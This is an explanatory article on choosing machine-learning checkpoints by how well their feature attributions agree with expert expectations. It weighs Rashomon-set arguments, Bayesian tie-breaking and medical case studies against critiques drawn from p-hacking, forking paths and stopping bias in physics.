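# Selecting model checkpoints by agreement with what experts expect the model to use

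## How a checkpoint is chosen, and where expert beliefs enter

Attribution-guided selection is a way to choose which version of a machine-learning model to keep. Training produces many saved versions, and several often predict about equally well while relying on different inputs. To choose among them, or to decide when to stop training, some practitioners measure what each version relies on and keep the one closest to what experts thought a good model would use. For example, experts would expect a model that detects a tree species in photographs to respond to the tree and not to the sky behind it. Published examples come from immunology and image recognition, among other fields. Defenders hold that a model that relies on the right inputs will predict more reliably. Critics answer that a model picked for agreeing with experts cannot serve as evidence that the experts were right. Others would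 accept the practice if researchers wrote down their expectations before training starts.

### Training and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them step by step to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions on a set of examples get worse. An epoch is one pass through those examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, and each checkpoint is a complete, usable model.

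The last checkpoint is not always the best, because a network that trains for long enough can fit chance patterns in its examples that do not recur elsewhere. Practitioners therefore divide their data into a training set for adjusting the parameters, a validation set for comparing checkpoints, and a test set for estimating how the chosen model will do on new data. They set the test set aside until the choice is final. The highest of several noisy scores is high partly by luck, so if the test set helped to pick the checkpoint, its estimate will tend to be too high. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) describes the typical procedure as saving several checkpoints and keeping the one with the best validation performance. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), the researchers compared the initial model and five later checkpoints on a development set (another name for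 a validation set), chose the one at iteration 100, and only then ran the final test.

Picking the checkpoint that does best on the validation set requires a measure of performance. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) examined how much the choice of measure matters, using 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. For each run they computed a gap, (m* − m) / m*, where m* is the best test score at any epoch and m is the test score of the checkpoint that the validation rule picked. They trained some of their image classifiers on cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. For these classifiers, with the same training, the 95th percentile of the gap in accuracy was 0.183 when they picked checkpoints by validation cross-entropy and 0.018 when they picked by validation accuracy. This means that in the worst 5 per cent of cases, picking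 by cross-entropy lost at least 18 per cent of the best accuracy the run had reached, and picking by accuracy lost about 2 per cent or more.

The choice of measure matters more with early stopping, because the measure also decides when the run ends. Training usually halts once the validation measure has failed to improve for a fixed number of epochs (20 in this study), and the practitioner keeps the best checkpoint so far. A measure that is good for choosing a checkpoint can be bad for deciding when to stop. On the tabular data, again with cross-entropy training, Apicella and colleagues used macro-F1, which weights every class equally, as the target. Choosing from the full run by macro-F1 gave a 95th-percentile gap of 0.171, against 0.312 for cross-entropy. With early stopping, macro-F1 did worse than cross-entropy, with a gap of 0.434 against 0.335. No criterion was best in every setting.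 The study covered only measures of predictive performance, so it did not test expert agreement as a criterion, but it does show that no way of picking a checkpoint is neutral, even without expert beliefs.

### What an attribution is

An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to a model's output. Usually the feature is an input, though it can also be something inside the model. A linear model shows the idea. Suppose that a model forecasts the flow of a river from the day's rainfall, in millimetres, at two gauges, A and B:

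flow = 10 + 2A + B

Both gauges average 5 mm, so the average forecast is 25. When both read 8 mm, the forecast is 34, which is 9 above average. Each gauge's share of the 9 is its coefficient times the distance of its reading from its mean, so gauge A gets 2 × (8 − 5) = 6 and gauge B gets 1 × (8 − 5) = 3.

Most models have no such coefficients. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP adds features to the prediction one at a time. A feature's SHAP value is how much adding it changes the expected output, averaged over all possible orders. The SHAP values for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one. Chen, Janizek and colleagues explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that for a linear model,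 the usual form of the calculation reduces to the multiplication above.

With images, the features are pixels, and the common tool is a gradient heat map. It colours each pixel by how fast the model's score for a label such as "tree" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Some variants use gradients at a late layer of the network instead and produce a map of regions.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveyed the main families of such methods and concluded that none is free of assumptions. Even the river example assumes that the day should be compared with an average day. If it were compared with a dry day instead, the same model would yield 16 for gauge A and 8 for gauge B.

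Faithfulness is how correctly an attribution shows what the model relies on, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. If a model responds to the sky behind a tree, a botanist may find a faithful heat map implausible and prefer an unfaithful one that highlights the tree. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, find a similar division in the research literature between work that checks explanations against the model and work that asks whether they suit human understanding. Agreement with experts is a numerical measure of plausibility, so it is informative about the model only to the extent that the attribution is faithful.

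### Equally good models, different inputs

Suppose the two gauges stand close together and nearly always show the same reading. Then the models 10 + 3A, 10 + 3B and 10 + 2A + B will make nearly the same forecasts. On the 8 mm day all three forecast 34, but the attributions to A and B are 9 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 9 in the second, and 6 and 3 in the third. Their validation losses will be nearly the same unless the validation data include a storm that hits one gauge and misses the other.

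The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made it precise. Take a class of models F, a reference model f* (typically the best one available) and a margin ε. The Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of f* + ε }

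The margin is a matter of judgement. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that it be as large as possible while the extra loss still has little or no practical significance, because a larger margin leaves more models to choose from.

Fisher and colleagues also define a measure of reliance that does not require a heat map. They scramble a feature's values across the examples, so that it carries no information about the outcome, and divide the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The lowest and highest ratios in the Rashomon set show how little or how much a good model can rely on that feature. For gauge A, the lowest ratio is 1 because the model 10 + 3B does not use it.

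Correlated inputs are the most obvious reason why good models differ, but large neural networks also differ because they have so many parameters that they can reach the right answers in many ways. Training lowers the loss whichever cue the model uses to reach them. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) describes image classifiers that use cues people cannot see or would treat as secondary. He also reports that changing only the random starting values can change how otherwise equal models behave outside the standard test.

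Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues trained 390 networks on synthetic DNA sequences in which the positions of the meaningful patterns were known (*Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*). Among the 327 networks that met a high threshold for predictive performance, test performance did not correlate with how clearly the attributions picked out the true positions. Checkpoints from a single run would probably resemble each other more than these networks did, since the networks were trained separately and had differing designs. There is less evidence on single runs. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) follows one network over 2,000 epochs, with an explanation at each checkpoint that rebuilds the network's scores from a weighted set of past cases. The rebuilt scores became accurate before the thirty most heavily weighted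 cases stabilized. These explanations use cases rather than input features, but the result suggests that what an explanation ranks highest can keep changing late in training.

### From a belief to a choice of model

An expert expectation is an expert's belief, formed before seeing the model, about what a good model should rely on. Using it requires an agreement score, which measures how closely the model's attributions match the expectation. In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues used photographs that may or may not contain kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. Experts marked the pixels that belonged to the trees. The agreement score is the chance that a randomly drawn pixel inside the marked area has a higher attribution than one drawn from outside it, averaged over the images. A random map would score 0.5, and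 a score of 1 means that in each image every tree pixel has a higher attribution than every non-tree pixel.

They then used the score to choose among finished checkpoints. Each run lasted 50 epochs and left 50 candidates, which they ranked on validation data by

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × agreement

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary selection, and setting it to 0 ignores accuracy. At values in between, better agreement can offset worse predictions, so the formula may select a checkpoint outside a narrow Rashomon set. A more cautious rule would fix ε first, then maximise agreement only among the checkpoints within it.

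Researchers can also use an expectation to decide when to stop training. In *Rational Multi-Modal Transformers for TCR-pMHC Prediction*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a receptor on an immune cell will bind a given fragment of protein. They judged the model's attributions against 274 crystal structures, which show the parts of the two molecules that lie close together when bound. The agreement score is the share of the top quarter of positions by attribution that are also in the top quarter by closeness. From epoch 300 of a 500-epoch run, they compared keeping the checkpoint with the best score against keeping the one with the lowest training loss. They present this as an early-stopping criterion, although they tested it as a way to choose among checkpoints. The expectation is about as well founded as such expectations get, since it rests on measured structures,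 but it is still an assumption that a good predictor must attend to the closest positions.

Researchers who let the training run finish before choosing a checkpoint can later check whether another one predicted just as well while relying on different information. If they end the run once agreement with the experts stops rising, they can only compare the checkpoints saved up to that point.

Finally, researchers can build the expectation into training by adding to the loss a penalty that grows as the model departs from it. Rudin and colleagues give the general form as average loss plus a constant times a penalty, and *IMPACTX* (2025) is a recent example of building explanations into training. A penalty changes the model's parameters, whereas stopping and choosing only select from the checkpoints that ordinary training produces, so they can't find a model that relies on the expected features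 if none of those checkpoints does. The term attribution-guided selection covers stopping and choosing but not penalties.

### What the model uses and what matters in the world

The claim that a model relies on feature F describes a fitted function, but people often treat it as evidence that F matters in the rivers, immune cells or other things being modelled. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or a similar method, LIME, and found that about 42.5 per cent treated explanations of a model as evidence about the underlying data. In simulations where they knew the true relationships, they found that accurate models could still yield explanations with the wrong direction or ranking of effects.

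The ambiguity also affects attribution methods. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One version of SHAP breaks the correlations between features, and it gave body mass index no credit. Another version keeps the correlations, and it gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues call the first version "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". For the river model 10 + 3B, the second version splits the 9 units about evenly between the gauges, although gauge A plays no part in the forecast. Scoring checkpoints this way could therefore reward one for a feature it does not use. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise recommends the version that breaks the correlations when the aim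 is to explain the model. The version "true to the data" does not reveal causes either. Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

Suppose a hydrologist expects gauge A to matter because it stands inside the river's catchment, while gauge B stands just over the ridge. The team has all three river models and keeps 10 + 3A. That model does rely on gauge A, but the rainfall records fit gauge B equally well, and the team's choice doesn't change that. The hydrologist may be right, based on maps and fieldwork, but the selected model adds almost no evidence beyond showing that the data do not rule gauge A out. The evidence would be stronger if every model in the Rashomon set relied on gauge A, so that the low end of Fisher and colleagues' range was well above 1. The result could not then be due to someone's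 preference among the good models in that class.

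## The case for choosing the model that relies on what experts expect

Defenders of attribution-guided selection are making a claim about which model to use, so they can accept that keeping the river model 10 + 3A proves nothing about gauge A. A team that must issue a forecast tomorrow has to pick one of its three models, and defenders see no good reason to ignore the hydrologist's knowledge and choose by a tiny difference in validation loss.

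### Choosing at no cost in accuracy

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues make the fullest case for this position in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024). They start from a standard result in learning theory. If several models are equally complex and fit the data equally well, it should not matter which one a practitioner picks, as long as new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Practitioners therefore usually keep whichever model the algorithm returns. Rudin and colleagues argue that if the choice does not reduce accuracy, users can base it on other criteria, such as fairness, simplicity or agreement with domain knowledge.

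Their main example is a dataset on loan defaults from the credit-scoring company FICO. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, reached a test accuracy of 73.1 per cent. A two-layer additive model, which combines several small risk scores, reached 73.8 per cent. Both figures varied by about two points between test samples, so the gap means little. Yet the models rely on different inputs. When the researchers scrambled the data on how much of their revolving credit borrowers had used, the logistic regression's prediction loss rose by 23 per cent and the additive model's did not change. A lender with good reason to think that revolving debt matters could therefore choose the logistic regression and lose almost no accuracy.

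Users may not always have such a choice. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when two borrowers with identical records behave differently. The argument applies less directly to image networks, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, although D'Amour reported that these networks can also perform equally well on a standard test and differ elsewhere. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) suggest trying many different methods on the dataset as an easy check. If the methods do about equally well without overfitting, the dataset's Rashomon set may be large, and it may be worth searching for models that "rely more on features that we can trust".

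Domain knowledge can also make up for faults in the data. Rudin describes a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and refine the problem. Rudin credits this process with raising accuracy. The engineers did more than choose among finished models, so the example supports consulting experts in general more than it supports using their expectations to select a model.

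### Searching the set of good models

A user can only choose among models that someone has found. In the usual workflow, an expert objects to a model, a programmer adds a constraint and retrains, and the expert then objects to something else in the new model. Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. They propose computing the Rashomon set once and letting the expert search it.

For decision trees, which predict by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, this has recently become much easier. With ten features and four levels of questions, a set may contain more than a trillion trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduced an algorithm that lists the trees from best to worst, so users can stop when they have enough. It runs up to 100 times faster than its predecessor. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile,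 McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, an algorithm that is faster still because it does not guarantee a complete list. On a dataset with 472 features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds, while the 2025 algorithm took more than 34 hours. Where the researchers could compare its output with the full set, it found over 98 per cent of the trees on average. A simple loop can then pick out the listed trees that use a required feature or avoid a forbidden one.

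*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes listing every good neural network as generally intractable, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the usual substitute, a finite sample of good models. The checkpoints of one training run are a small sample of this kind, so even if none of the checkpoints agrees with the experts, a good model that does may still exist.

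Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, search part of the Rashomon set for image networks. Their networks compare regions of a new image with stored examples, called prototypes, and add up the weighted similarities. The researchers freeze everything except these final weights. Near the best weights the loss is roughly bowl-shaped, so the weights that keep it below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. To remove a prototype, the program searches the ellipsoid for a point where that prototype's weight is zero. If it finds one, the user gets a corrected model within seconds; otherwise, the program reports that removing the prototype would push the loss over the limit.

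The researchers tried this on a network that classifies skin lesions. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either responded to areas outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The program warned against removing the tenth, and when the researchers overrode it, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. This supports the approach, because the limit on loss guards against plausible human judgements that would do serious damage. A selection rule that weighs agreement against accuracy without such a limit lacks this protection.

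### Prior knowledge as a tie-breaker

The argument so far treats models as tied when their scores are close. With a small validation set, even scores that look different may amount to a tie. Suppose that checkpoint A relies on the features experts expect and classifies 82 of 100 validation cases correctly, while checkpoint B relies on other features and gets 84 right. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n cases is

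√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.82 × 0.18/100) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points, which is almost twice the gap. Testing both checkpoints on the same cases makes the comparison sharper, since only the cases on which one is right and the other wrong can separate them. But even if there are just two such cases and B gets both right, a fair coin would favour B that strongly one time in four.

Published comparisons often have the same weakness. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined papers from a leading 2023 conference. In the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images and the best method's median lead over the runner-up was one point of accuracy. They estimated that 86 per cent of these papers had more than a 5 per cent chance that the winning method was not really better. Establishing a one-point lead would require at least eight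 times as many images. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the variation that comes from retraining with a different random seed. In their simulations, with one point of such variation and fewer than 300 test cases, even a six-point lead did not bring the risk that the winner was not really better below 5 per cent. This variation matters less for a choice between two saved checkpoints, whose parameters no longer change, than for claims about training methods.

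These thresholds are for publishing a claim, however, and a team choosing a checkpoint has to pick one anyway. If it knows nothing else, it should still pick B. The Bayesian argument is that the team does know something else, and that Bayes' rule gives the way to combine it with the scores:

odds that A is better, given the scores = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more probable the scores are if A is the better model than if B is. Suppose that one of the two is better by two points on new cases, and the team wants to know which. Suppose also that they differ on 10 of the 100 cases, with B right on six and A right on four. A true two-point lead would mean that the better model wins 60 per cent of such disagreements, so the likelihood ratio is

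(0.4⁶ × 0.6⁴) / (0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) = (0.4/0.6)² ≈ 0.44

The scores are therefore 2.25 times as probable if B is better, which is weak evidence. If the experts' knowledge puts the odds at 3 to 1 for A, the scores reduce them to 3 ÷ 2.25, or about 1.3 to 1, so A is still more likely to be the better model. If the scores had been equal, the ratio would have been 1, and any expert belief better than chance should have decided the choice.

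The same calculation shows the argument's limits. The experts' expectation outweighs B's lead of two cases only if experts are right more than 69 per cent of the time in situations like this one. With 1,000 cases and the same percentages, B would win 60 disagreements and lose 40, and the scores would favour it by about 3,300 to 1. Hardly any expert belief deserves enough confidence to outweigh evidence that strong.

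The argument also rests on three premises. First, the experts' belief must identify the model that will predict better more often than chance would. Knowing that a feature matters in the world is only indirect evidence of this. Second, the experts must have formed their belief from data other than those used to compare the models. A hydrologist who came to favour gauge A by studying the same rainfall records would be counting those records twice, once in the prior odds and again in the likelihood ratio. Third, the attribution must be faithful. If the heat maps are unrelated to what the checkpoints rely on, choosing by agreement is the same as choosing at random among tied models. The team would lose little accuracy, but it would be mistaken about why it should trust the model it kept.

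### When conditions change

Larger validation sets weaken the tie-breaker argument only if their cases resemble those the model will be used on. Validation cases often come from the same hospital, camera or website as the training data. A model may then use a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the collected data but not elsewhere. The shortcut also works on the validation data, so the model scores well, and adding more cases from the same source will not reveal the problem. An expert may spot it at once, as doctors did with a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

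In a well-known demonstration from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, researchers trained two classifiers on old newsgroup messages to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One classifier could use everything in the messages, including headers and authors' names. For the other, the researchers removed many features that would not carry over to other texts. They then tested both on web pages about the same two subjects.

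| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by the newsgroup score would have kept the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The researchers showed people recruited online, who had only basic knowledge of religion, which words had driven each classifier's decisions on a handful of messages. Most of them picked the other classifier, even though it scored more than five points lower on the newsgroup messages. If the argument from changed conditions is right, it can justify giving up some validation accuracy for a model that relies on more sensible features.

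In a simulation, the researchers deliberately made the validation scores useless. They added ten artificial features that were linked to the right answer in the training and validation data but not in the test data. Then they trained models until they had pairs whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. A simulated user who distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the explanations could usually identify the better model.

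Both experiments show that explanations can reveal a shortcut that validation scores miss. But the simulated user was designed to be right about which features to distrust, and headers and names are easy to recognise as irrelevant to religion. The results are weaker evidence about subjects where experts may be wrong, or about checkpoints from an ordinary training run, which Jia and colleagues tested with their kahikatea photographs.

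### Two examples from medicine

Clinical researchers have used this reasoning in practice, although the two studies below chose among algorithms and input features, and not among checkpoints.

Levy, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries*, compared 12 algorithms for predicting which hospital patients would develop bedsores. They had records of 57,227 stays, of which only 241 involved such an injury. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with an injury than to one without. Logistic regression scored 0.91, while random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, scored 0.89. SHAP values showed that the logistic regression relied heavily on poor nutrition, activity and moisture. The other two models relied less on these factors and more on smoking.

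The researchers recommended logistic regression. They argued that the tree-based models disregarded nutrition and activity, which earlier studies and their own medical expert considered important, and that these models might draw clinicians' attention to the wrong things. In general, they thought a domain expert should choose, from among the best-performing models, the one whose variables best match clinical judgement. The expert's view of these variables had support outside the dataset, because nutrition, activity and moisture are part of the Braden scale, a standard bedside score for the risk of bedsores. But logistic regression was also the simplest of the three models and had the highest score, so the researchers would probably have chosen it anyway. They also took its performance as evidence that it was closest to the true model, but the test set contained only about 48 injuries, too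 few for a lead of 0.02 to support that conclusion.

Clinicians influenced the model more directly in *Decision Trees for Predicting Mortality in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation* (2021), by Mamprin, Zelis and colleagues. They wanted to predict which patients would die within a year of the operation, which replaces a heart valve through a catheter. Of the 270 patients in the study, 30 did. The researchers trained a first model on all the available information, ranked the features by average SHAP value and discussed the ranking with cardiologists. They then trained the final model on features that the cardiologists had confirmed and that also helped prediction, including kidney function, anaemia and earlier implants such as pacemakers. The final model reached an AUC of 0.83. Two existing one-year risk scores had reached 0.72 and 0.66, but other researchers had tested those on other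 patients. The final model identified about 11 of the 30 patients who died.

Mamprin and colleagues present the combination of technical and clinical analysis as a more solid basis for the model. However, they did not compare the final model with one built without the clinical analysis, so we cannot tell from their results how much the cardiologists contributed. They also ranked the features using all 270 patients, including those on whom they later tested the model, which tends to make the test results too favourable. The cardiologists discussed the features only after seeing this ranking. For example, the team used temperature and seasonal illness to explain why the month in which a patient recovered mattered. This explanation may be correct, and the team found a similar seasonal pattern at another hospital. But the idea came from the same 270 patients, and the Bayesian argument requires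 experts to form their beliefs from other data.

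## The case that selection produces the agreement it then reports

If the ranking in that study had favoured a variable other than the month of recovery, the cardiologists might have explained that variable just as well. Critics think attribution-guided selection has a worse version of this problem. A team that keeps the checkpoint closest to the experts' expectation makes agreement more likely. If it then reports that the model relies on what the experts expected, that result largely reflects the team's choice of checkpoint.

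Suppose, with invented figures, that the last checkpoint of an ordinary run would agree with the experts 60 per cent of the time if they are right about the world and 20 per cent of the time if they are wrong. Agreement is then three times as probable if they are right, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. A team that searches the whole run for a checkpoint that agrees might find one 95 per cent of the time if the experts are right and 80 per cent of the time if they are wrong, which lowers the ratio to about 1.2. That checkpoint may have a higher agreement score than the last one and look more convincing, but it is much weaker evidence that the experts are right.

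Critics can point to other sciences in which researchers' choices helped to produce the results they expected.

### One experiment, many analyses

Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least as large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. This error rate holds only if the researchers fixed the analysis in advance. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated what happens when researchers have some freedom to choose the analysis. For each scenario they generated 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect and counted how often at least one analysis came out significant.

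A researcher who could pick either of two related outcome measures, or their average, found a false effect 9.5 per cent of the time. Adding ten participants to each group whenever the first twenty gave no significant result led to a false effect 7.7 per cent of the time. The rate was 11.7 per cent for a researcher who could adjust for gender, and 12.6 per cent for one who could drop one of three experimental conditions. A researcher who could do all four found a false effect 60.7 per cent of the time. The rate rises so steeply because the choices multiply. Three choices of outcome measure, two sample sizes, three ways to treat gender and four ways to compare the conditions allow 72 analyses of one experiment.

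Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to support an impossible claim. They reported that students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song, with a p-value of 0.040. Everything in the report was true, but it did not mention a third song, a series of other questions, or that the researchers had checked the results after about every ten participants. The researchers also adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

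A team that compares a model with an expert expectation has similar freedom. It can choose the attribution method, the test images and the cut-off for a match, such as the top quarter of positions in the immune-receptor study. Three attribution methods, four cut-offs and 50 checkpoints give 600 possible comparisons. The simulated error rates do not apply here, because the 600 results would be closely related and the team does not have to call any of them significant. But the team still has far more than one chance to find agreement. Searching good models for one whose explanations support a desired conclusion is called X-hacking.

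The simulations show how much damage flexibility can do, but they don't measure how much it has done. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) found clear signs that selection had inflated the sizes of published effects, but gave more reason to trust their direction. Selecting checkpoints by agreement may similarly produce scores that exaggerate how well the model matches experts' expectations, even if those expectations are right on the whole.

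### Forking paths

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) accept that most researchers don't try hundreds of comparisons and report the best, but argue that the problem of multiple comparisons remains. A researcher may run a single, reasonable test and still have chosen it in response to the data. Had the data come out differently, the researcher would have run a different test that seemed just as reasonable.

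Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics problem when it concerns health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either finding would support the theory, and in either case the researcher would have reported only one comparison. Gelman and Loken argue that the analyses the researcher never ran still matter, because a p-value depends on what would happen with other data, so anyone who uses one has to consider what they would have done with those data.

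A hypothesis stated early can still leave open how to test it and which results would support it. The psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported evidence of extrasensory perception in students looking at erotic pictures, answered his critics by saying that his hypothesis came from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this but point out that the same theory could have accommodated other results, including students doing worse than chance. An expert's expectation can be just as loose. "The model should look at the tree" does not specify whether the trunk matters more than the leaves, how much attention to the sky is acceptable, or which checkpoint to judge.

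These choices can matter even when nobody wants a particular answer. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015), in *Many hands make tight work*, gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The estimates ranged from a slight tendency to show dark-skinned players fewer red cards to a strong tendency to show them more.

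Selection can favor agreement even when a team inspects only one checkpoint. A team might train for 30 epochs, inspect one heat map, see the tree highlighted and stop. It can honestly say that it made one comparison and did not search. But if the map had highlighted the sky, the team would have trained for longer or looked for a bug, so it was more likely to end up with a model that matched expert expectations than its single comparison suggests. The Bayesian argument for using expert knowledge to break ties has the same problem, because a team can choose its prior odds after seeing the heat maps. Simmons and colleagues reject Bayesian methods as a remedy partly because choosing a prior gives researchers another degree of freedom.

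### Stopping when the result looks right

Optional stopping means checking the results during an experiment and ending it once they are significant. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70 per cent of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop on the basis of interim results. A p-value moves up and down as data arrive, so someone who checks often enough has a good chance of seeing it below the significance threshold. In their simulations, a researcher started with ten participants per group, tested after each further pair and gave up at 50 per group, finding a false effect 22 per cent of the time. Testing only after every 20 additional participants per group reduced the rate to about 13 per cent.

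An agreement score can rise and fall during training, so a team that computes it after every epoch has more chances to find a high score than one that computes it three times.

Physics offers a closer precedent, since physicists usually know what answer to expect. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes stopping bias, in which an experimenter looks for mistakes and improves the analysis for as long as the result disagrees with expectations, then publishes once it agrees. Any mistakes that pushed the result towards the expected value stay in. Klein and Roodman grant that checking surprising results with special care is often sensible, but an experimenter who checks only those results will correct only the errors that push results away from the expected value.

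Their best-known example is the speed of light. Four measurements from between 1930 and 1940 were about 17 kilometres per second away from the value physicists later established. A later review of those experiments suggested that the investigator keeps looking for errors until the result is close to the accepted one: "Then he stops!" *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) likewise attributes the pattern largely to peer pressure, but it says the values of Hubble's constant, which describes the expansion of the universe, changed mainly because physicists discovered real errors.

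Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in 83 measurements of four particle properties. They used chi-squared, which adds up the squared distances between the measurements and a reference value, with each distance in units of the measurement's stated error. If the measurements scatter around the reference value as their errors imply, the total should be close to 83. It was 131 around the averages in print when each measurement was made, and 250 around the averages accepted in 2004. The measurements therefore lay closer to what physicists believed at the time than to the later values. Klein and Roodman are cautious about the cause, because they picked the four properties themselves and because experimenters who share a technique may also share an unnoticed error.

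Other cases are harder to explain innocently. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* (Jeng, 2005) describes a group that searched for free quarks, particles with a third of an electron's charge, on small metal spheres. The group reported charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, almost exactly what the theory required. After critics suggested that expectations had influenced the complicated calculations, the group added a secret random number to the data and removed it only after finishing the calculations. The charges were then 0.189 and 0.253, which fitted no major theory.

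The lecture slides *Blind Analyses* describe a case even closer to choosing among training runs. In the 1960s, experimenters reported that the signal of a particle called the A2 had two peaks where theorists expected one. They had discarded whole runs of the experiment that did not show two peaks. The detector was so complicated that they could always find some reason to reject a run. Neural networks are complicated too, and a team that dislikes a run's heat maps can usually find something wrong with its random seed, learning rate or data.

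Physicists responded by hiding the answer from themselves until they had finished the analysis. Klein and Roodman trace the idea to a 1907 test of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to add numbers by pawing the ground. When nobody in the room knew both numbers, Hans got the sum wrong, because he had been relying on onlookers for his cue to stop. In 1932 Frank Dunnington warned that an experimenter can "unconsciously work toward a certain value". He had asked his machinist not to tell him the exact angle of a part in his apparatus, so he could not calculate his result early. Modern blind analysis began around 1990 with a search for a rare particle decay at Brookhaven. In *Blind analysis*, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt the practice. Whether a similar precaution would work for checkpoints depends on what teams can fix or hide before training.

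### The story of the electron's charge

The most famous example of stopping bias is also one of the weakest. Feynman said in his graduation speech *Cargo Cult Science* (1974) that Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was slightly low because Millikan had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later results were each a little higher than the last, according to Feynman, because physicists looked harder for errors when a value was far above Millikan's than when it was close. He named none of the later experimenters and cited no source.

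Millikan's 1913 value was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, with a stated uncertainty of 0.2 per cent, as the American Physical Society's *August, 1913* recounts. The modern value is 1.602, which differs from his by more than three times that uncertainty. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) quotes Feynman's story and lists three later measurements, in the same units: 1.592 in 1928, 1.599 in 1929 and 1.603 in 1931. These rise as Feynman described, but they pass the modern value within three years. A longer list, in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), fits the story less well. Several X-ray measurements from 1935 cluster near the modern value, and two oil-drop results from 1936 lie on either side of it, at 1.607 and 1.585. SciPython counts only two measurements by other methods that seem tied to Millikan's figure, and the margin of error of one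 of them includes the modern value.

The delay also has a simpler explanation. The historian Gerald Holton told the American Physical Society that no other experiment improved on Millikan's for about a decade. DavePhD, a user of the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, quotes a 1935 review that openly compares two rival values, one from oil drops and one from X-rays. Physicists had noticed the conflict and were working on it. Some may still have behaved as Feynman said, but the published numbers are not enough to establish it.

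The better evidence concerns Millikan himself. He wrote that his paper covered every drop he had studied over 60 days, but Jeng reports that his notebook shows he left out a number of drops, many of them after he had calculated their charge. He often had good reasons, such as faulty equipment, but he excluded a few only because their charges were too far from the value he believed was correct.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

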